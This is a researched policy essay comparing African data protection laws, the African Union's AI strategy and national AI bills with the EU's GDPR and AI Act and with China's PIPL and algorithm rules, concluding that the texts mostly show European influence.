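# Do African data and AI laws follow the EU or China? The evidence on adoption

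## What it would mean for African law to follow Europe or China

Most African states now have a data protection law, which governs how companies and public bodies may collect, keep and share information about people. Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer. In July 2024 the African Union approved a non-binding Continental AI Strategy.

Legislators drafting data and AI laws usually look at what others have done, and the EU and China provide two major models. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, has applied it since 2018, and adopted the AI Act in 2024. China adopted the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) in 2021 and has a growing set of rules for algorithms and chatbots. Chinese companies, especially Huawei, have also built much of Africa's digital infrastructure. The question is whether African data and AI laws follow Europe, China or neither.

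Skeptics of Chinese influence answer that African statutes contain few rules from China, which they say shows that the Chinese legal model transfers poorly to other countries. Basu (2026) argues similarly in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that governments across the Global South use Chinese AI products selectively but have not embraced Beijing's vision of AI governance as a whole.

### The Brussels effect and the Beijing effect

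The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules abroad without any change in foreign law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) breaks this form into two decisions. When the EU passes a strict rule, a multinational company first decides whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second version for the rest of the world. It will sell one version if maintaining two would cost more than it loses by complying where it doesn't have to. According to *The Beijing Effect* (Erie and Streinz, 2021), Facebook tried both approaches. It first moved non-European users' data out of the GDPR's reach, and later offered GDPR-compliant settings to users everywhere, though not by default.

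In the de jure form, another state enacts a law like the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways this can happen. A government may think the European rules are good, or the EU may promote them in international bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, so that local rivals bear the same costs. Finally, the EU may attach conditions to trade. For personal data, the condition is the adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country protects data well enough for it to flow there freely from the EU. A government that wants this finding has a reason to write a law like the GDPR.

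Analysts disagree about how much of this is free choice. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, calls the result "regulatory imperialism". The legal scholar Paul Schwartz, whose work Erie and Streinz discuss, puts more weight on a growing worldwide consensus about data protection, for which Europe happens to have the most comprehensive model. A statute's text cannot settle the question, because imposition or consensus could produce the same clause.

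The Beijing effect is China's influence on how other countries govern data, exerted largely by supplying their digital infrastructure. Erie and Streinz, who developed the idea partly from fieldwork in Pakistan, meant it as a contrast to Bradford's Brussels effect. They agree with Bradford that foreign companies do not want to apply Chinese data rules worldwide, and note that most keep separate arrangements for China. China's influence comes instead from some governments emulating its "data sovereignty", the idea that a state should control the data on its territory, and from the work of Chinese companies abroad. These companies help set technical standards, notably for 5G mobile networks, and build the cables, data centers and platforms on which a developing country's digital economy will run.

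Erie and Streinz expected governments to endorse the principle of state and territorial control over data, in laws that would differ from one country to the next. They did not expect "legal transplants", which are rules taken from another legal system. An African statute with no wording of Chinese origin is therefore compatible with their theory, and counting borrowed clauses cannot refute it. The theory is hard to test on legal texts at all, because a government may want control over data for its own reasons. Siegmann and Anderljung use "Beijing effect" differently, to mean the spread of Chinese rules themselves. They thought this less likely than a Brussels effect, though possible in countries whose governments share the regulatory goals of the Chinese Communist Party. The skeptics' evidence bears much more directly on this version.

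### Four things that "following" can mean

Copying a text is the narrowest sense of following and the easiest to check. The check requires distinctive wording and the right order of dates. Li and Chen (2024), in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, applied it to China's PIPL. The GDPR applies to companies abroad if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. Article 3 of the PIPL applies to those abroad who provide products or services to people in China, or who analyze or assess their activities. The European provision first appeared in a 2012 Commission proposal. Li and Chen found nothing similar in Chinese legislation before the 2020 draft PIPL, and concluded that coincidence was unlikely.

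Laws can also share principles without sharing wording. South Korea's AI Basic Act of December 2024 uses the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency. But according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an essay from a Washington think tank, it requires no outside audit before launch, and its fines stop at about €21,000, while the EU's can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. Shared principles are also poor evidence of who learned from whom. Both the GDPR and the PIPL restrict the use of data to the purpose it was collected for. Li and Chen point out that many such principles go back to guidelines that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued in 1980, or to Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty that states outside Europe may join. The treaty belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, so even a plainly European principle in an African law may not have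 come from the EU.

Enforcing laws in the same way is a stricter test than having similar statutes. Peru has two AI laws modelled on the EU's, CEPA notes, but analysts doubt that it has the oversight to make them work. Erie and Streinz argue that only studying implementation can establish any framework's regulatory effect. That requires records of decisions and fines and some idea of what the regulator can afford to do, which a comparison of statutes doesn't provide.

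Finally, a country can use the same technology. A government may buy Huawei's Safe City, a package of cameras, networks and command centers for police and city authorities, without changing its statutes. Using foreign technology does not automatically change a country's law. Hewlett Packard, an American company, provided technology for the surveillance of Uyghurs in China, but China did not adopt American law as a result. Erie and Streinz nevertheless define data governance to include infrastructure as well as rules, because whoever builds and runs a network affects where data goes and who can reach it, regardless of the statute. Under that definition, a country with a GDPR-style law and a Chinese-built network is following both models at once.

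The skeptics' claim and the Beijing effect could both hold for the same country, because the first is about legal texts and, to a lesser degree, principles, while the second is about principles and technology.

### How to recognize each model

Li and Chen compared the GDPR and the PIPL article by article, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* sets out the AI Act's risk tiers. The contrasts below draw on these two sources and on China's own AI rules.

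| Matter | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | An independent authority in each member state | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), alongside ministries |
| Grounds for processing data | A closed list, including consent, contract and the "legitimate interests" of the data's user | A similar list, without "legitimate interests" |
| Individual rights | Access, correction, erasure and portability, resting on a fundamental right | Much the same rights, resting on an interest in civil law |
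| Sending data abroad | An adequacy decision, or safeguards such as standard contracts | A CAC security assessment, certification or a CAC standard contract |
| AI systems | Four tiers of risk, from banned uses to uses free of duties | Filing of certain algorithms and generative AI services with the CAC |
| AI-generated content | Disclosure duties and bans on particular abuses | State censorship and control |

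The regulator's independence is one of the clearest differences between the EU and China. The EU guarantees it constitutionally, in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, whereas China's CAC is both a government department and an office of the Communist Party. Leaving enforcement to a ministry does not alone show that an African law follows China, because the government may lack the money for a separate authority or may not want one.

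The European and Chinese models also differ in their rules on sending data abroad, although both allow standard contracts and certification. Only the European model uses an adequacy test, which is a judgment on the destination country's law. Under China's security assessment, the state reviews the export itself and weighs the risk to national security. Consent can sometimes justify a transfer under the GDPR, whereas the PIPL makes it an extra requirement that is never enough by itself. The CAC relaxed its export rules in March 2024, but Li and Chen judge that the procedures still center on the state.

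The GDPR features in the table remain in force, although a proposal to amend the regulation was still before the EU's legislators on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The AI Act has changed more, though it keeps its four tiers. It bans uses such as social scoring, puts strict duties on high-risk systems such as those for recruitment or loans, requires transparency from chatbots, and leaves systems such as spam filters alone. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mention delays in technical standards and in member states' supervisory arrangements. An African government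 can therefore copy the text of Europe's high-risk rules, but there is no European enforcement of them yet for it to follow.

China's 2022 rules require companies to file recommendation algorithms with the CAC if the algorithms could sway public opinion, and its 2023 measures put a similar duty on generative AI services. A filing duty like this in an African law would be a fairly specific sign of Chinese influence. Content controls would be a less specific sign. China censors AI output much as it does other online material, according to an AFP report, eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), but Basu observes that democracies such as India and Indonesia also block content and shut down the internet, and attributes the spread of such controls mainly to domestic politics. Some new Chinese rules are not distinctive to China either. Its rules in force since July 2026 seek to curb emotional dependency on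 AI companions, and in September the European Commission proposed something similar to protect children.

### What the models share, and since when

It is hard to tell from a law's grounds for processing and individual rights whether it follows the EU or China, because China took much of its own law from Europe. Besides the rule on companies abroad, Li and Chen match the PIPL's definition of personal information, its rules on withdrawing consent and on parental consent, and its rights of access, correction, erasure and portability to provisions of the GDPR. The duties to appoint a data protection officer, assess the impact of risky processing and report breaches also match. The borrowing began before the GDPR. A draft bill that a Chinese government office commissioned in 2005 resembled the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive.

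Li and Chen do not consider this a straightforward Brussels effect. China had no realistic prospect of an adequacy decision because of the scale of its state surveillance, and it had little commercial need for one. They compare the PIPL to a spacecraft that swings past a planet to gain speed and then flies elsewhere, because Chinese legislators gained a tested design and some legitimacy from the GDPR but still aimed for state control of cyberspace. This account of motives is an inference, since the public has little access to China's legislative process, though the evidence of textual borrowing is much stronger.

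The GDPR and China's PIPL both include a right to data portability, so an African law with that right matches both models. Europe is the more likely source because its model is older, but a drafter after 2021 could have taken the right from the PIPL. Only features that the two models don't share can show which one a law followed, and some of those are less exclusive than they look. National security appears throughout the PIPL, for example, but Finland's 1987 data protection act also referred to the security of the state. Distinctive wording would be better evidence. For sensitive data, the PIPL requires "separate" consent where the GDPR requires "explicit" consent, and a drafter is unlikely to use the Chinese term by accident.

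Before the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021, China had no comprehensive data protection law. It had criminal penalties for trading in personal information, a general 12-clause decision from 2012, brief additions to consumer law, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, which largely exempted the public sector. An African parliament legislating in 2015 could turn to Convention 108 or the 1995 Directive but had no comparable Chinese law to consider, so the absence of PIPL rules from its statute is not evidence of its view of China. The skeptics' inference is sound only for laws written or revised after the PIPL appeared, and revisions often keep the structure of the older, European-style act. Data localization, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country, is a partial exception because the Cybersecurity Law offered a Chinese example from 2016.

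Unlike with data protection, China adopted AI rules before the EU did. Its rules on recommendation algorithms date from early 2022, while the EU adopted the AI Act only in May 2024. An African official drafting an AI policy in 2023 could therefore consult binding rules from China but only a proposal from the EU.

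## What the data protection laws show

By April 2026, 44 African countries had a data protection law and 37 had a working authority to enforce one, according to *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a map of 54 countries by CIPIT, a research center in Nairobi. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) gave figures of 45 laws and 39 authorities the same month, citing a report by the payments company Yellow Card. Such counts date quickly, and Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* alone recorded a new law in Burundi and a new authority in the Republic of Congo.

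Cape Verde passed the first of these laws in 2001, and *Comparing African Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf and Cottier, 2020) counted 32 by April 2020. About three-quarters of the countries that have a law today therefore had one before China's PIPL. Newer laws and revisions are a better test of Chinese influence. According to *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025), revisions now matter more worldwide than first-time laws.

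### Comparing the texts

Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar, has surveyed the world's data protection laws every two years since 2011 and tabulated their main features. The 2025 survey covers 172 countries. Cottier and Greenleaf (2022), in *Data Protection*, compared African laws more closely, checking 35 of them for 38 standard features grouped by the European instruments that contain them.

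| European instrument | Examples of features | Presence in African laws |
|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 (1981) | Correction, access, security | Nearly universal: 35, 34 and 33 of the 35 laws |
| 1995 Directive | Extra protection for sensitive data, independent authorities | Clearly consistent |
| GDPR and the 2018 update of Convention 108 | Reporting breaches to the regulator, right to be forgotten | Limited, mostly in new or updated laws |
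| GDPR only | Data portability, fines based on turnover | Scattered |

European influence is clearest in the older parts of the laws. Some of the similarity comes from copying, often from another African country's law, so a drafter could adopt European rules without consulting a European text. Article 28 of Senegal's 2008 law allows data files to be linked only if this causes no discrimination or loss of rights, and the same sentence appears in the laws of seven other African countries. Cottier and Greenleaf trace a line of influence from France's 1978 data protection law and the 1995 Directive to Senegal's law, then to a binding act of the West African bloc ECOWAS, and then to the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data.

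All 38 features appear in European instruments, so the comparison measures how European a law is and could miss a rule of Chinese origin. However, Cottier and Greenleaf separately listed a few features peculiar to African laws, such as privacy rights for the dead, and none of these is distinctively Chinese. They also found very few standards from outside Europe, such as the duty to report data breaches, which began in California in 2003, and these had arrived through European channels.

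In *African Data Protection Laws*, Boshe, Hennemann and von Meding (2022) reviewed national laws alongside the instruments of the African Union and the regional blocs. They found that African legislators regularly drew on EU-style laws and that the EU pushed for this. In *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order in Africa*, Boshe and Goberna Caride (2024) counted about eight African countries that had revised, or were revising, older laws to align them with the GDPR. They wrote that China and the United States are strong economic players in Africa, but that their influence on legal development "has yet to be seen".

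That remark is weaker evidence than it looks because it cites the 2022 article, which Boshe co-wrote, so the two works are not independent. Three of the four countries that had finished their revisions, Benin, Mali and Mauritius, did so in 2017, well before China passed the PIPL. Boshe and Goberna Caride describe China's law as relatively new and think it could become influential later, partly because they think China and many African states share communal values.

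### Kenya's Act beside the GDPR and the PIPL

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) helps test whether provisions that match the PIPL are evidence of borrowing, because it was passed before the PIPL and cannot have borrowed from it.

| Provision | Kenya's Act | GDPR | PIPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Section 2 | Article 4 | Article 4 |
| Companies abroad | Section 4 | Article 3 | Article 3 |
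| Impact assessments | Section 31 | Article 35 | Article 55 |
| Automated decisions | Section 35 | Article 22 | Article 24 |
| Data portability | Section 38 | Article 20 | Article 45 |
| Correction and erasure | Section 40 | Articles 16 and 17 | Articles 46 and 47 |
| Breach notification | Section 43 | Articles 33 and 34 | Article 57 |
| Data protection by design or default | Section 41 | Article 25 | No direct equivalent |
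| "Legitimate interests" as a ground for processing | Section 30 | Article 6 | None |
| Adequacy test for sending data abroad | Yes | Article 45 | None |

Seven of the ten provisions have counterparts in both the GDPR and the PIPL, so only the last three point to Europe alone. The African regional instruments do not mention impact assessments, as Nwankwo and Otieno observe in a 2024 book also called *African Data Protection Laws*, so Kenya probably took them directly from the GDPR.

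The Act differs from the GDPR in some ways, however. According to Digital Watch's *Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019*, it applies to anyone abroad who handles the data of people located in Kenya, so it reaches further. It also allows a minister to order that certain processing take place in Kenya, a form of data localization.

Kenyan courts have also used the GDPR, an influence that a comparison of statutes would miss. In a 2018 case brought by the Bloggers Association of Kenya, one side argued that the court's interim orders left Kenyans exposed to liability under the GDPR. In a 2020 judgment, the court itself noted that the Act had adopted the GDPR's definition of personal data. Boshe and Goberna Caride cite another 2020 judgment, in a case brought by the Nubian Rights Forum, as an example of the GDPR guiding interpretation.

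### Nigeria and the laws passed since the PIPL

Nigeria went further in 2020 by giving the GDPR a formal role in its own rules. That year's framework for implementing the national data protection regulation gave the GDPR and European judgments on it "persuasive effect" wherever the Nigerian rules lacked a principle or process. Nigerian officials and judges were to consider European law but were not bound by it. The framework also treated every EU country as having adequate protection. The Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 has since replaced this arrangement.

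The 2023 Act and other laws passed after the PIPL could contain Chinese features. The clearest signs of Chinese influence would be "separate" consent for sensitive data, a state security assessment for data exports, or a regulator that is also a party office. Botswana's 2024 Act is the best documented of these laws. According to *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, it distinguishes "controllers", who decide how to use data, from "processors", who act for them, and requires data protection by design and default. "Controller" and "processor" are the GDPR's terms, and the PIPL has no direct equivalent of the design duty. The think tank describes none of these three Chinese features in the Act, though it was not looking for them.

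Nigeria's Data Protection Act is based on general principles and covers every sector. A bill to amend it would require social media companies to open offices in the country. That would give the state more control over foreign platforms, but the Future of Privacy Forum connects the bill with Nigeria's own history of regulating social media, which includes ad hoc bans. Seychelles looked beyond Europe in its 2023 Act, which recognizes the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a certification system that the United States helped found and China has not joined.

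*Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey) lists Cameroon, Ethiopia and Malawi as also having passed laws in 2024. A directory of laws cannot show where their clauses came from, so we are still only assuming that China did not influence these three.

### Trade with Europe as an explanation

None of these comparisons explains why legislators chose European models. In another chapter of the 2024 book, Fidler argues that trade is a large part of the reason. The EU has tied data protection to market access, so the states that trade most with Europe have the most to lose if their laws don't conform.

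Fidler counted data protection laws in 35 of 55 African states in 2023 and added Mozambique, which protects data only in its constitution. The European Commission's 2022 trade factsheets supplied each state's rank among the EU's trading partners and the EU's rank among that state's partners in goods trade. Fidler then sorted the states into groups by the legal steps they had taken and compared the groups' median ranks.

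| Legal steps taken | State's rank among the EU's partners | EU's rank among the state's partners |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Convention 108 or its update, with or without a domestic law | 77th | 1st |
| Passed a domestic law but signed no convention | 94th | 2nd |
| Signed the Malabo Convention but no European one, with or without a domestic law | 107th | 2nd |
| None | 131st | 3rd |

The closer the trade tie, the stronger the commitment to European-style rules, which fits the theory. Fidler also considered whether states were reacting to new international instruments. Adoption rose between 2010 and 2014, before the GDPR, and so many initiatives overlapped that dates alone could not separate their effects. East African states legislated only after the GDPR and the 2018 update of Convention 108, while West African adoption rose earlier, around the time of the Malabo Convention. But the Malabo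 Convention cannot have prompted most of its signatories to legislate, because about 53% already had a domestic law when they signed and 27% still had none. The other 20% passed one after signing.

African states did not adopt the European model for cybersecurity as they had for data protection. The Council of Europe had offered the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but they wrote their own treaty at Malabo, with fairly similar content. Fidler interprets this as resistance, in which having their own rules mattered more to states than changing the content. The states that signed the Malabo Convention tended to be more vulnerable, judging by undersea cables, since Fidler treats having few as a sign of vulnerability. Coastal signatories had an average of 2.58 cables in 2021, against 3.46 for coastal non-signatories. For data protection the relationship reverses, with an average of 3 cables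 for coastal states that have a law and 2.15 for those without. Fidler argues that states could resist on cybersecurity because rejecting the Budapest Convention carried no penalty as clear as losing market access.

The evidence from colonial history is less clear. Fidler uses French rule as a second sign of vulnerability, and former French colonies were more likely to sign the Malabo Convention. But they also make up 48% of the states with data protection laws and 62% of the African signatories of Convention 108, compared with 36% of all African states. Fidler suggests that France may have lobbied its former colonies, and adds that trade still matters among them. Those with a law rank 84th on average among the EU's trading partners, and those without rank 162nd.

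These are correlations between small groups, and Fidler acknowledges that trade is only one possible variable. Larger economies trade more with Europe and may also find it easier to draft laws and staff a regulator, so comparing medians doesn't separate the effect of trade from that of economic size. The trade figures are from 2022, although many of the laws are much older. The study doesn't measure trade with China, so it cannot show that any state weighed the two markets and chose Europe. It explains which states legislated or signed a treaty, but largely assumes that the content of the laws is European.

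### Adequacy, treaties and domestic aims

No African country has an EU adequacy decision yet, though that is the obvious goal if market access is the motive. Kenya is the closest to getting one. Šimek announced the EU's first adequacy dialogue in Africa at a conference in Nairobi (*Opening remarks*), and the talks began in 2024. The two sides concluded the technical negotiations in November 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). Each must still formally adopt a decision on the other, and the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue* (24 November 2026) announced that they would now begin doing so. The arrangement could help Kenyan outsourcing and financial companies that handle European customers' data.

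Kenya's data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, said there were few gaps to examine in the adequacy talks with the EU because Kenya's Data Protection Act largely mirrors the GDPR (Privacy Laws & Business, *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*). The talks began five years after the Act passed, so they do not prove that Kenya wrote it to get an adequacy agreement.

There is better evidence of why Mauritius followed the EU. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the country amended its 2004 law twice to improve its chances of an adequacy decision, when it wanted European investment in outsourcing. Its data protection office cited compliance with the GDPR as a reason for replacing that law in 2017. Mauritius is still pursuing adequacy, and Morocco announced plans in 2025 to reapply, according to Tech Hive Advisory. The hope of an adequacy decision can evidently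 influence legislation for decades even if the EU never grants one, which is why Greenleaf and Cottier called the EU's influence "aspirational".

Convention 108 is a firmer commitment, because states must join it without reservations. Only five African states have joined: Cape Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia. The convention may explain parts of their laws, but most African countries with a data protection law have not joined it.

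Colonial ties help explain the laws' wording and institutions. French-speaking countries set up commissions modelled on France's regulator, the CNIL, and French-speaking authorities share expertise through a network. Elsewhere, an EU-funded project of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped the regional blocs draft model laws. Greenleaf and Cottier thought these regional texts had more practical effect than the Malabo Convention, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers the blocs' influence on national laws minimal. Fidler also saw little growth in adoption immediately after most regional texts appeared. Both views could be right, since a model law may supply the wording without prompting any government to legislate.

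Governments also have domestic aims. Botswana rewrote its law because the 2018 version left the regulator's independence and powers unclear. Calls to amend Kenya's Act grew stronger after a parliamentary inquiry into Worldcoin, a company that collected sensitive personal data there. Boshe and Goberna Caride lean towards the view that African laws are mainly a response to economic threats, because the laws put less emphasis on privacy as a human right than on consumer confidence and cross-border data flows. These aims are compatible with a European text, since a government that wants outsourcing contracts or a stronger regulator still needs a model, and the GDPR is the one European customers recognize.

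### Departures from the European model

Several African laws leave out principles that the GDPR treats as basic. Boshe and Goberna Caride found no transparency principle in the laws of Algeria, Egypt and Mauritania, and no principle of integrity and confidentiality in Ghana's. Nigeria's rules lacked data minimization and purpose limitation, though this finding predates the 2023 Act. They wondered about a possible motive for omitting transparency, but could not tell whether any of the omissions was deliberate.

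The Malabo Convention, in force since 2023, departs from Europe more openly. Under Article 8, data protection must respect individual rights while also recognizing the prerogatives of the state, the rights of local communities and the purposes of businesses. Boshe and Goberna Caride link this to the communal outlook of the African Union's human rights charter, which contains no right to privacy. The treaty dates from 2014, seven years before China's PIPL, so the clause on state prerogatives was not taken from that law. Boshe and Goberna Caride also found that no national law had yet adopted the Article 8 requirement.

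Other departures are more practical. Eswatini allows class actions, following a Southern African model law, and Kenya's regulator has a formal scheme for settling disputes out of court. In Algeria, Mauritania, Rwanda and Tunisia, heirs can inherit rights over personal data. Many countries still require companies to notify the authority of their data processing or get its permission, a system that Cottier and Greenleaf call cumbersome and out of date. Requiring prior permission gives the state more control, but it is also an older European practice. The departure closest to Chinese law is data localization, which Boshe and Goberna Caride found in Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa.

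### Enforcement

Seychelles passed a data protection act in 2002 but repealed it in 2023 without ever implementing it. For two decades, any comparison of legal texts would have counted Seychelles as a country with a law. CIPIT's figures imply that at least seven countries now have a law but no working authority. A working authority may still lack money, staff or independence, which the counts do not measure.

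Enforcement is increasing. WeeTracker reports that Uganda obtained its first criminal conviction under its data law in July 2025, when a court jailed a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent. Nigeria's commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice about $500,000. Kenya's regulator has issued many decisions against digital lenders, some of them repeat offenders. Companies there have appealed so often that a professional body wants a special tribunal to reduce the High Court's caseload.

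Like European regulators, these authorities issue fines and face appeals. But regulators with the same statute can choose very different targets, and most of the African cases reported so far involve private companies. They show little about whether a regulator would act against its own government, which is when independence from the state would matter most.

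## What the African Union's AI strategy and national AI drafts show

AI policy is a fairer test of Chinese influence than data protection, because China's first AI rules were already in force when the African Union wrote its Continental AI Strategy and when Kenyan senators received an AI bill. But Africa has few AI laws to examine, so most of the evidence comes from non-binding strategies and bills that may never pass.

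### How the African Union wrote its strategy

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The African Union Commission had developed it from a framework that a communications committee approved in November 2023, and had held online consultations in April 2024. The acknowledgments list officials from African Union bodies, the regional blocs, the African Development Bank and UNESCO, and mention UNESCO's technical support but no funder. Staff from the African Union's mission in Brussels contributed, but the list includes nobody from an EU or Chinese institution.

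The strategy's survey of AI programs in Africa includes some backed by Western donors. Canadian and Swedish agencies support an observatory on responsible AI, which the strategy recommends using to carry out its plans, and Germany's development agency offers training and advice. The survey mentions no similar Chinese program. Donors could shape policy through the experts they support, but the survey doesn't show that these donors changed the strategy's text.

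The strategy recommends that states first apply or amend existing laws, including those on data protection, consumer protection, competition and intellectual property, and then look for gaps in areas such as protections for gig workers, standards for government purchases of AI, and approval of AI used as a medical device. The strategy also calls for independent oversight bodies, impact assessments and public registers of AI systems in use, with instructions for making complaints. A regional ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to build large AI systems with a significant effect on African societies.

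The strategy does not bind the member states, which are responsible for turning it into national policy. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe it as guidance that could lead to a binding regional instrument.

The strategy names three foreign examples of "emerging best practices" in AI regulation: the EU AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act, and the UK's Artificial Intelligence Regulation. The list ends with "etc.", so it isn't exhaustive, but it includes Canadian and British proposals that had not been enacted and omits China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. This is better evidence of a preference for Western models than the absence of Chinese clauses from a 2015 data protection act. Elsewhere, the strategy describes China as a major investor and research power, but not as a source of rules.

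### Whether its principles are European

The strategy's eight guiding principles resemble UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI more closely than they resemble the AI Act.

| Principle in the strategy | Closest international language |
|---|---|
| People-centered AI | OECD: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
| Human rights and human dignity | UNESCO: a value with almost the same name |
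| Peace and prosperity | UNESCO: peaceful societies and a flourishing environment |
| Inclusion and diversity | UNESCO: diversity and inclusiveness |
| Skills, public awareness and education | UNESCO: awareness and literacy |
| Ethics and transparency | Both |
| Local first | No close match |
| Cooperation and integration | General support for cooperation in both |

The wording on people-centered AI is the clearest sign of borrowing, because it repeats the name of the OECD's first principle almost exactly and adds "cultural renaissance". But borrowing from the OECD or UNESCO texts doesn't show whether the influence was European or Chinese. UNESCO's members, including China, adopted its recommendation unanimously, and the G20, which also includes China, based its 2019 AI principles on the OECD's.

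Some of the strategy's more specific recommendations do suggest European influence. It calls for privacy by design and by default, a GDPR duty with no direct equivalent in China's PIPL, and for "risk-based" regulation, the approach of the AI Act. However, Okolo and Raji point out that the strategy groups risks by the kind of harm instead of its severity. Its categories are environmental damage, problems within systems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. A legislator could not derive the AI Act's four risk tiers from these categories.

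The strategy's recommendation on AI in education cites both the Beijing Consensus, which came out of a 2019 UNESCO conference in Beijing, and later UNESCO guidance. These texts recommend data protection and an age limit for using chatbots alone, neither of which is distinctively Chinese. China can evidently help shape a UN text that African officials later use, but that text may contain little of China's own law.

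### What few references to China can show

In *Strategic paradox*, published by the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, Turobov (2025) examined 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. The texts rarely mentioned outside powers. They referred once to China's Belt and Road Initiative, which finances infrastructure abroad, and occasionally made comparisons with Europe and the United States. Turobov thinks this fits a policy of keeping good relations with several powers while presenting AI governance as African-led.

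The count is weak evidence about influence. Officials can borrow a rule without crediting it, as Chinese legislators did when they took much of the PIPL from the GDPR. An organization that wants to keep its diplomatic options open also has reason not to name its sources. Most of the 99 documents were broad digital policies or communiqués, where a foreign AI law would rarely come up anyway. References to Europe were scarce too, even though the strategy's list of best practices shows some European influence.

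Turobov also found that the documents consistently reject imported ethics and the copying of other regulators. Effoduh (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, arguing that the strategy and several national initiatives use foreign models with little adaptation to African legal traditions and ways of knowing. The two claims are partly about different things, because a government can say it rejects copying and still copy. Most of the eight principles have close international counterparts, which gives Effoduh some support, but the four categories of risk are a real departure from the AI Act.

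Bradford's account of American, Chinese and European "digital empires" explains how rules spread, but Spiniello (2026) objects in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire* that it makes everyone else look like a recipient. The African Union can also use a common strategy to coordinate its members before international negotiations, so knowing where a clause came from doesn't show what African governments intend to do with it.

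### The national bills

More than 20 African countries had a national AI strategy or policy framework by April 2026, according to *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026). Bills are more useful for comparison than these documents because they have to specify who must do what. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), the technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u identified a trend of African states adopting the EU's approach to AI regulation, citing mainly bills in Kenya and Ethiopia.

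| Country | Latest known status | Risk tiers or registration | Nearest foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | A committee recommended in December 2026 that the Senate not proceed | Four tiers, with registration of high-risk systems | EU AI Act |
| Ethiopia | Draft law tabled by June 2026 | Bans on unacceptable risks and requirements for lower ones | EU AI Act |
| Morocco | Considering legislation in June 2026 | Not settled | Probably the EU, judging by its data protection rules |
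| Nigeria | Four combined bills passed second reading in the House in December 2024 | Risk assessment without tiers in one of the bills | No single model |

Kenya's AI bill is the clearest case of a draft following the EU. Senator Karen Nyamu's bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026 and would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). It has four tiers of risk, and TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) reports that the top tier bans cognitive manipulation, social scoring by governments and intrusive surveillance. High-risk systems, in fields such as healthcare, banking, education and law enforcement, would need human rights impact assessments and registration. The bill also refers to the EU's AI Act, according to Vellum's *Examining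 Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, so there is little doubt that the tiers came from that law.

A Kenyan Senate committee rejected the bill over fears that its penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation, Ngugi (2026) reported in October in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. In December the committee recommended that the Senate drop the bill and wait for a national policy, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. Kenya has therefore not yet adopted the European model that one senator chose. The committee's objections don't suggest that it wanted a Chinese model.

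Nigeria's proposals are harder to match with a foreign source. Okolo and Raji examined one of the four bills, on controlling the use of AI, and found general principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. The bill requires risk assessment but lacks the EU's risk tiers, though this difference does not bring it closer to China's approach. It also omits the OECD's principles on sustainability and inclusive growth.

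Morocco has no final AI law to compare with the EU's or China's. Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, says that the country has kept its data protection framework close to European norms and has a reason to do the same with AI because it wants to be an AI hub for European markets. Egypt, which is also considering a law, relies more on central direction through a national AI council. Sidney connects this strong state role with Egypt's own development planning, though it could look Chinese.

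South Africa has moved more slowly. Sidney describes its approach to AI legislation as cautious and consultative, although its data protection law already restricts automated decisions.

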